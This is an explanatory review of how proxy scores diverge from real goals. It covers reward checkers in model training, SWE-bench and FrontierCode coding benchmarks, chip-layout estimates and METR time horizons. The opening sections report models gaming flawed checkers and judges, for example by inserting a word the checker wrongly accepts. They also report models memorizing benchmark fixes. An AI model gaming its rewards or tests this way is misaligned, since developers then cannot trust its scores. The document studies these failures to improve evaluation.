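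Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one controlled test, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and the model's success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model with a clean checker. Another model, trained with a language model as judge, gave "Thought Process:" as 94% of its responses because the judge accepted it. False rejections do less damage and mostly slow learning, though models sometimes find odd ways around them. One model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected its English answers.

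A false acceptance does little harm if the model can't learn to trigger it. In a study of a programming benchmark with weak tests, the training reward was 8.4 points too high, but success on separate problems barely changed. Models also differ in which flaws they discover. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge to see when exploitation began. According to Gupta and Joshi, exploitation took between 68 and 478 training steps to begin, and the models never exploited two of the eight biases.

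These results are partly good news for open-ended tasks. If human raters disagree about an essay more or less at random, their disagreement should mostly just slow training down. But a rubric that never mentions conciseness errs in the same direction every time, and the model can learn to exploit this. Occasional checks by a trusted judge help only to a limited extent. In one of the reviewed experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth step got a stalled model learning again, but preventing a collapse took one on every second step, which is more often than an expert could mark essays.

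The review's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review's conclusions about which errors matter are therefore better established for mathematics than for medical advice or fiction.

### What human judges have tested

The multiple-choice and keyword methods still use a program as the checker, but it checks only a choice between two texts or the presence of certain phrases, not the whole task. A rubric lets the model write freely but relies on a judge that makes mistakes. Jin and colleagues' environment combines elements of both, rewriting the request into requirements that a language model then assesses. Each method lets developers reward more kinds of work, but the model can still drift on a smaller scale by putting its effort into the parts of an essay or application that earn points.

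That would still be acceptable if the whole essay or application got better, and the most direct way to find out is to ask people to judge it. Of the four approaches, only rubrics have been tested this way. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared research plans a model wrote before and after rubric training, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgments, give or take about five points. When the experts marked the plans against the rubrics, the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the criteria and the original model's met 73.8%, although the experts tended to be lenient.

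Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite when their panel judged medical and scientific answers without a rubric, but both the judges and the tasks were different. A research plan probably benefits from covering everything, while a worried patient wants a short, accurate answer. Rubrics that mostly reward completeness would then suit research plans much better than medical advice, so a good result on research plans is weak evidence that such rubrics would work for medical advice.

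The evidence for the other approaches comes from automated benchmarks, many of which use a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's responses were about as long as those from reward-model training, so a judge's bias toward long answers probably doesn't explain their gain. Jin and colleagues report no user trial, although a few people playing the poker game would soon notice a dull design or an accuracy counter stuck at 100%.

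## Passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software projects decide which proposed changes become part of the code. They are good end-to-end judges of AI-written software because a change they reject never reaches users. Their time is scarce, so AI developers mostly rely on automated tests. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had already passed the tests.

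### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard benchmark for coding agents for about 18 months. Each task is based on a resolved issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of edits. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two kinds of tests used to check the patch. Some tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch. Others already pass and must keep passing, to detect patches that break something else. The agent never sees the tests and gets no partial credit.

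The tests come from the change that originally resolved the issue, and some of them check for details specific to that fix. In one task, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn reports that the code ignores a setting called "copy". The project's developers decided to warn users that the setting was obsolete. The test requires the same warning word for word, so an agent that made the setting work instead would fail.

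To remove unfair tasks like this one, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewing each task. They ruled out 68.3%, and OpenAI picked 500 of the rest. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of these and more than an hour for only 45. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 in August 2024, and by early 2026 the best model solved 80.9%.

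### What the maintainers decided

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5). METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

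Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. METR assumed maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, after a small check in which maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one of 27 tasks.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To measure the inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to acceptance, so they didn't think the rejected ones were poor. To adjust for the inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means the model's patches were accepted as often as the human ones.

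The size of the correction can be worked out from two of METR's results. Let S be the percentage of tasks on which the models passed the tests, and M the percentage on which the maintainers accepted the patch, both averaged over the five models. METR reports the gap before and after correction:

S − M = 34.9

S − M/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 23 and S about 58. The models passed the tests on 58% of the tasks, and maintainers accepted their work on 23%, or 33% after the correction. Of the patches that passed the tests, maintainers turned down about 61% before the correction and 42% after it, which METR summarizes as roughly half.

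The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. With a sample of that size, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which were already in their projects. That would make the human acceptance rate too high and the gap look larger than it is.

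METR sorted the reasons for rejection into four groups:

- Code quality: the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- Damage to other code: the patch fixed the issue but broke something else.
- Core functionality: the patch didn't fix the issue, or had bugs.
- Other reasons that the maintainers didn't specify.

The tests were never meant to measure code quality. The other two named reasons reflect worse on the benchmark, because its tests exist to catch such faults. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers did not accept many more of its patches, because many of the extra passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker there than Anthropic's models.

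METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark has few long tasks, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

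These results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, while human contributors normally get comments and revise their work. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents. Its models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so they are much weaker than those of late 2026.

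### Is the gap growing?

On average, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the corrected acceptance rate (standard error 5.5). METR treats this as weak evidence that the gap is widening, and its estimate depends on which models and projects are included. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap widened by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but narrowed by 12 in scikit-learn.

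Even a firm finding that the gap was widening would not show that maintainers were accepting a smaller share of passing patches. Before the correction, the yearly difference was 15.5 points, which by the same algebra as above implies that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted the same 58% of passing patches, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year and the gap would have widened by about 12, slightly more than METR found. The results therefore fit a constant or slowly improving acceptance rate for passing patches. Test scores exaggerated the models' ability throughout, but that ability was rising too, so this differs from the drift critics warn about, in which a score keeps rising after the thing it was meant to measure has stopped improving.

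### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. The first reason given in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is that the tests reject correct patches, the opposite of the error METR studied. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test requires a function name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch without that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task hadn't requested, such as fixes for two further issues that the original developer had handled at the same time.

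Of 138 tasks, 59.4% had faults, which is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks could be solved only by luck, a model could honestly score at most about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

Because METR counted every failing patch as a rejection, these unfair tests could explain part of its result, but not all of it. If the same 16% applied to METR's tasks, the models had fixed all of those issues correctly, and maintainers had accepted the fixes at the usual 58%, the corrected acceptance rate would rise by about 9 points. That would still leave a gap of about 15 points.

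OpenAI's second reason is that the models' training data included some of the answers, because the projects and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt other models for up to 15 turns and test what they had memorized. Every model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the description and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter from a later version of the software, and GPT-5.2 recalled that parameter in its written reasoning. A model that has memorized a fix can pass an unfair test, so each fault made the other harder to notice.

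OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, and later audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review backed by researchers found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

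Both benchmarks reused tests that developers had written to check one change during a long discussion with colleagues. Reusing them costs little because they already exist. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluating models, which costs far more.

### Writing down a maintainer's judgment

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built its 150 tasks from projects that they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours, so the whole set took more than 6,000. Cognition reuses the tasks for every model and runs each model five times at every reasoning setting, which produces 750 patches per setting. By comparison, the four maintainers in METR's study reviewed 296 patches in total.

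The maintainers do their judging in advance, by writing down what would make them accept or refuse a patch. Software then applies their criteria in several ways:

1. Ordinary tests check that the patch does what the task asks.
2. Commands build the project and run its style checks.
3. The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes there could not have detected the problem.
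4. When a correct patch uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to the patch before they run. This avoids the rejections that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.
5. Limits on files and changed lines catch patches that alter more than they need to.
6. A language model reads the patch and grades qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

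Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that fails any one of them. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

One published task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see identical text, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changes where the new function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

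Each task's author tests the criteria by trying to get a passing score with a wrong solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria unfairly reject it. Devin also looks for loopholes. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe this figure in one place as a reduction in false acceptances and in another as a reduction in both false acceptances and false rejections.

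The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro but 29.3% on what were apparently the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has tasks from 55% more projects than the first version, with 43% more blockers and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request implies but doesn't state. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, the agent should fix both.

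Cognition includes hidden criteria for requirements that it thinks a good engineer would infer. This comes close to what OpenAI objected to, which was hidden tests for requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer. Nobody could guess the exact wording of scikit-learn's warning, but a careful engineer might look for a second copy of a bug. Inferring the requirements in between depends on knowing the project, so the benchmark's fairness depends on the maintainers who wrote the criteria.

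Cognition gives these scores for eight models, each at its best reasoning setting:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
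| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. No patch can score more than 1, so the model must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

### Is this the next proxy?

FrontierCode's score is a proxy for whether a maintainer would accept a patch, since no maintainer actually decides on the patch being scored. Its usefulness depends on how closely it matches the decision a maintainer would make, and on whether it will still do so once developers train models to raise it.

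Cognition has an incentive to train for it, since it sells a coding model as well as running the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company made SWE-2 by giving the open model Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning. The reward is

R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is what the attempt cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at each reasoning setting. Earlier versions of SWE-2 helped to make the checkers harder to fool. The announcement led with its score on FrontierCode 1.1.

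SWE-2 came third among the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0, which appeared nearly seven weeks after the model. Kimi K3, the model it was built from, fell just as far, so the drop alone doesn't show that SWE-2 was trained too narrowly for the old benchmark. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so its extra training still helped on the new tasks. This is only one model and one pair of benchmarks from the same company, but a comparison like this would show if gains on a benchmark had stopped carrying over to new tasks.

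The design also resists some of the failures that Mahmoud and colleagues saw in training with rubrics, where the model learned to pad its answers because nearly all the credit came from including things. FrontierCode's limits on files and lines penalize padding. Cognition doesn't publish the tasks, so models are less likely to memorize them. The weakest points are the language models that grade readability and adapt the tests. A model trained against similar judges could learn to write patches they overrate, and flawed patches would then pass.

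Epoch AI's pages label *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info". Good automated scores don't guarantee that an employer would be satisfied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The best test would be to repeat METR's study on FrontierCode. Maintainers who hadn't written the criteria would review a mix of human patches and model patches that cleared every blocker, without knowing which were which. If they accepted both kinds equally often, the score would be working as intended. Repeating this every year with new models would show whether the score still matched maintainers' decisions. A few hundred reviews would cost much less than building the benchmark did.

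Such a study might also find that the benchmark is stricter than the maintainers. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers had found edge cases the project had missed. One of the merged changes contained a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes and reviews more of their code. Criteria written in 2026 will keep reflecting that year's standards until someone pays the maintainers to revise them.

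## Estimated and final quality in chip layout

Once a chip layout is complete, software can calculate how much power the chip will draw, how fast it will run and how much silicon it will cover. That calculation takes hours for each layout, while a rough estimate takes less than a minute, and researchers who build automatic layout programs have mostly optimized the estimate. Because the final quality can also be measured, unlike the readability of code, chip layout is a good place to see the effect of how quickly a measure can be computed, on its own.

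### Placing the large blocks

A chip usually combines some large ready-made blocks, called macros, with a great many small logic gates, called standard cells. Memories are typical macros. Ariane133, an open-source processor design that researchers often use for testing, has 132 macros and about 169,000 cells. The design software works in stages:

1. Logic synthesis turns code that describes the circuit into a list of components and the connections between them. Each connection, called a net, joins two or more pins.
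2. Macro placement positions the large blocks.
3. Cell placement fits the small gates around them.
4. Clock-tree synthesis adds the network that carries the clock signal.
5. Routing draws the wires, first roughly (global routing) and then exactly (detailed routing).

The software can work out the final timing with confidence only after detailed routing. A signal must travel from one storage element to the next before the clock's deadline. Engineers record the lateness of the worst path and the total lateness of all paths that miss their deadlines.

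Macro placement programs need a score long before that point. The usual one is half-perimeter wire length. For each net, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins and adds its width to its height:

estimate = sum over all nets of (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

The smallest rectangle around a net with pins at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (5, 1) is 5 wide and 4 high, so the net's estimated wire length is 5 + 4 = 9. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, and the estimate is exact for this net because wires of length 4, 3 and 2 can connect the three pins to the point (3, 1). With four or more pins, the estimate can be too low. Four pins at the corners of a 5 by 5 square get an estimate of 10, but the shortest wiring that joins them is 15 long.

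Google's AlphaChip, published in *Nature* in 2021, used reinforcement learning to place macros one at a time. Its reward was the negative of a weighted sum of three estimates: wire length, congestion (too many wires competing for the same space) and density (too many components in one area). Researchers still dispute whether others can reproduce its results. Later programs often optimized only wire length, sometimes counting only the wires between macros, whose length a program can calculate without placing any cells.

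### Six programs on real circuits

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested such programs through the whole layout process. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, has 20 circuits, including processors, a small graphics chip and network controllers. They ran six macro placement programs on the eight circuits that contain macros. Two of the programs search by trial and error (simulated annealing and WireMask-EA), two adjust positions by following gradients (DREAMPlace and AutoDMP), and two use reinforcement learning (MaskPlace and ChiPFormer). OpenROAD, a free set of design tools, then completed every layout in the same way.

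The table gives each program's average result relative to OpenROAD's own macro placer, which scores 1. Lower is better in every column.

| Program | Estimated wire between macros | Actual wire after routing | Worst lateness | Total lateness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.54 | 1.01 |
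| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

Five of the six programs cut the estimate by 14% to 35%, but all six used more power than OpenROAD and had worse timing on their worst path. MaskPlace had by far the worst estimate of the six but the best timing.

The results for individual circuits also show that layouts that beat OpenROAD on the estimate were no more likely to have less total lateness. The six programs produced 48 layouts in total, and 29 of these had a shorter estimate than OpenROAD's layout of the same circuit. Of those 29, 12 (41%) also had less total lateness, compared with 8 (42%) of the 19 layouts with a longer estimate.

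### Short wires and late signals

The estimate could fail because it predicts wire length badly or because wire length predicts timing badly, and Wang and colleagues found evidence of both. An estimate based only on wires between macros correlated weakly with actual wire length. An estimate based on every net, which requires placing the cells first, predicted actual wire length very well. But even actual wire length correlated only weakly with timing.

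On Ariane133, AutoDMP used 17% less wire than OpenROAD, but its worst path was twice as late and its total lateness was three times as large. Long wires slow signals down, so the design software inserts buffers, small amplifiers that break a wire into shorter segments. Wang and colleagues traced AutoDMP's poor timing to its smaller number of buffers. Having fewer buffers also reduced area and power, so the layout looked better on everything except speed. Total wire length can improve while speed gets worse because it counts all wires equally, whereas a chip's speed depends on its slowest paths.

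The benchmark is limited because it has only eight circuits with macros and its baseline comes from the same software that finishes the layouts. The academic programs also couldn't set a minimum distance between macros, so they sometimes packed them too tightly for the later stages. That problem comes as much from the programs' rules as from the quantity they optimized.

The results also vary from circuit to circuit. On one of the eight, AutoDMP halved the wire length and cut total lateness by 68%. *MacroAgent* (2026) similarly reports, with the commercial design tool Innovus, that its method for removing overlaps between macros gave worst lateness 43% lower on average than DREAMPlace's on five circuits. The paper attributes this to shorter wires. Saving wire can help a lot when the starting layout wastes it, but much less when the layouts are all reasonable already.

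*See it to Place it* (2026) gives two other reasons for using the estimate. First, the final figures depend on buffering, routing and other later steps, so they don't measure the placer's work alone. Second, many academic test circuits lack the files needed to calculate timing and power. ChiPBench largely removes the second problem. The first reason has some merit, but sending every layout through identical later steps, as Wang and colleagues did, makes the comparison between placers fair, at least for that set of tools.

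### Scoring layouts closer to the end

Optimizers can stop at any stage between a crude estimate and the whole process. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) made 20 layouts of each of ten circuits by changing the settings of one macro placer, and ran all 200 through to the end. They then compared the ranking by worst lateness at each stage with the final ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

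| Score taken | Average hours per layout | Correlation with final worst lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wire length | under 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Timing before the clock tree | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 3.7 | 1 by definition |

With 20 layouts per circuit, the average correlations are uncertain by about 0.07, so wire length may be slightly informative. All 200 layouts came from a single placer, and a wider range, including some terrible ones, would probably raise the correlation. But an optimizer has to choose among fairly good layouts, where the estimate seems of little use. Global routing gives most of the information for about a twentieth of the compute.

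Chen and Han used this finding to train a neural network that predicts timing after global routing. Generating the 5,000 training examples took 63 hours on 16 parallel processes. Running them all through the full design flow, at 3.7 hours each, would have taken about 48 days on the same processes. The network's output changes smoothly as components move, so DREAMPlace could optimize it along with wire length and density. A second program then made small adjustments. After detailed routing of five circuits that were not in the training data, the worst lateness was 22% lower and the total lateness 51% lower than with OpenROAD's placer.

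The gains on wholly new designs are probably smaller. Three of the five test circuits are close relatives of training circuits, and the improvements on the other two were 15% and 38%. Chen and Han also tuned the weight of the timing target on one of the five test circuits. The network is a proxy, and optimizing against it for too long can make the real result worse. In one run, the true timing improved for about 20 adjustment steps and then got worse as the layout moved away from anything the network had seen in training.

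*PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) uses final quality figures to guide its search. It routes several different layouts, picks the best, and then uses the routed results to rearrange the macros in up to four more rounds, keeping every other step fixed. On one processor design, the total lateness of the five layouts it tried differed by a factor of 2.9, although their areas were within 1% of one another and their power within about 4%. Most of the possible improvement was therefore in timing, which the wire-length estimate predicts worst. The method helped less when the slowest paths ran between standard cells, because moving macros affects those paths only indirectly.

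Much work still optimizes an estimate that is quick to compute. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) minimizes half-perimeter wire length, citing the computation that exact routing requires. Several programs take a further shortcut and reward wire length after every macro, because a reinforcement-learning placer learns slowly if its only reward comes after the last one. *Re2MaP* (2025) reports that these programs tend to bunch the macros together, which makes the final chip worse. It also notes that human experts still largely decide the final macro layout in industry.

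### OpenAI's changes to AMD's chips

In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits for its own chip, Jalapeño, and for the chip maker AMD. The models rewrote the code that describes the circuits, for example by changing how a calculation divides into steps or letting two operations share hardware. This work happens before macro placement.

*OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), gives a detailed account of OpenAI's chip design work with AMD. After each rewrite of the circuit, tools from the design-software company Synopsys checked that it still behaved as before and assessed its power, performance and area. OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% on these measures for parts of AMD's flagship graphics chip that engineers had refined for years. It says the two companies made about a year's engineering progress in under five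 months.

The 14% is the best result on some part of the design, not a 14% speedup of the graphics card, and it doesn't separate power, speed and area. It also comes from design software, not a finished chip. Leiphone explains why early savings may not last. Merging two adders that never work at the same time reduces the gate count at synthesis, but data then have to travel to the shared adder through extra switches and longer wires, and the layout may need more buffers. AMD's own decisions are better evidence that the gains are real. It included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and put others into later versions. It also confirmed gains of under 10% on an important part of its next flagship processor.

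OpenAI's processor-design benchmark scores designs before layout. Models had to improve two small open-source processors or design replacements from a written specification. A design scored zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, the score combined the instructions completed per clock cycle with a clock speed estimated by Yosys, a free synthesis tool. Across 9,881 scored runs, models generally did better starting from the specification than editing the existing design. Some of that advantage may come from an easier task, because the specification could leave out features of the original, such as its performance counters, and the area limit was generous.

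Jalapeño has gone further, since it has been manufactured. One multiplier that a model rewrote takes about 15% less area after synthesis and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two, and the changes work in the finished chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, at peak output, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems it was compared with. This score is as close to the real goal as any in chip design, but it shows little about the models' contribution, because it measures the whole chip, and the engineers also chose the memory, the network and everything else.

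### What a hundred hours buys

Finding a layout with a better score takes more attempts. Suppose a program generates layouts at random, their true quality follows a normal distribution, and the program keeps the layout with the best score. We can then use the computing times and correlations that Chen and Han measured to calculate the quality of the layout it keeps after 100 computing hours.

| How the program spends 100 hours | Layouts scored | Expected quality of its choice, in standard deviations above average |
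|---|---|---|
| Estimated wire length | at least 10,000 | −0.1 |
| Timing after global routing | 500 | 2.6 |
| Full process | 27 | 2.0 |
| Global routing for 400, then the full process for the best five | 400 | 2.8 |

Using the fastest score to choose among 10,000 attempts is no better than picking one at random. The full process scores layouts perfectly, but 27 attempts are too few to find the best ones, and a slightly less accurate score applied to 500 attempts finds better layouts. This advantage shrinks as the number of hours grows. At 10,000 hours, global routing alone reaches about 3.6 and the full process about 3.5. Real optimizers learn from earlier attempts instead of sampling at random, which probably makes attempts more valuable, but it also gives them more chances to exploit a flawed score.

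The improvement in the last row takes the fewest resources and needs no new tools. The full process takes only 18.5 of the 100 hours when a program runs it on just the finalists. Manufacturing is different because nobody can afford to make five finalist chips and keep the best. OpenAI took nine months to get from Jalapeño's initial design to a version ready for manufacture, and every choice in that time had to rely on some kind of estimate.

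## How agents do when success is hard to check

Anyone with the right equipment can measure a finished chip's speed and power draw. Much of the work people now give to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, has no comparable measurement. For example, colleagues may disagree for weeks about whether an experiment designed by an agent is good. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI published measurements of how agents do on this kind of work, two days apart. The results added to a debate about how far standard benchmarks overstate agents' abilities.

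### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which its study of maintainers also used. METR calculates it at two success rates, 50% and 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours should succeed on about four in five tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where the number comes from:

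1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an estimate.
2. The agent tries each task six times and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for attempts that cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

The curve can be written as

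p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, H / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in how long a task anyone would trust them with.

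The time horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to each task, whom METR compares to new hires, so somebody who already knows a project may need much less time.

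The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

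### METR's November update

In the original trend, time horizons doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). By the spring of 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. The newsletter Understanding AI noted in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones, making it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

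On 20 November METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (the full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure"). The new suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace.

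The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting earlier in the year, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which probably adds to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that only METR's unpublished data could rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and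 horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

METR tested models' judgment with two tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is METR's own work, so the researchers knew what a good design looked like and could have used one. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This kind of test has to use human verdicts as its reference, so a model with better judgment than the referees would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. There is no sign that this explains the current shortfall, but it will make later results harder to interpret.

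Accounts of the first test differ slightly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Both quote METR's grade for the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal's wording fits that grade better, because a design near the borderline could easily contain a useful idea even if a researcher wouldn't adopt it as it stands.

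Agents made real progress over the year on a task with no automatic score. But two grades a year apart don't establish a rate of growth, so nobody can compare it with a tenfold rise in time horizons. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. This leaves unresolved the dispute between Anthropic and Toby Ord over whether judgment follows the same curve as coding with a delay or a slower curve of its own.

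### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

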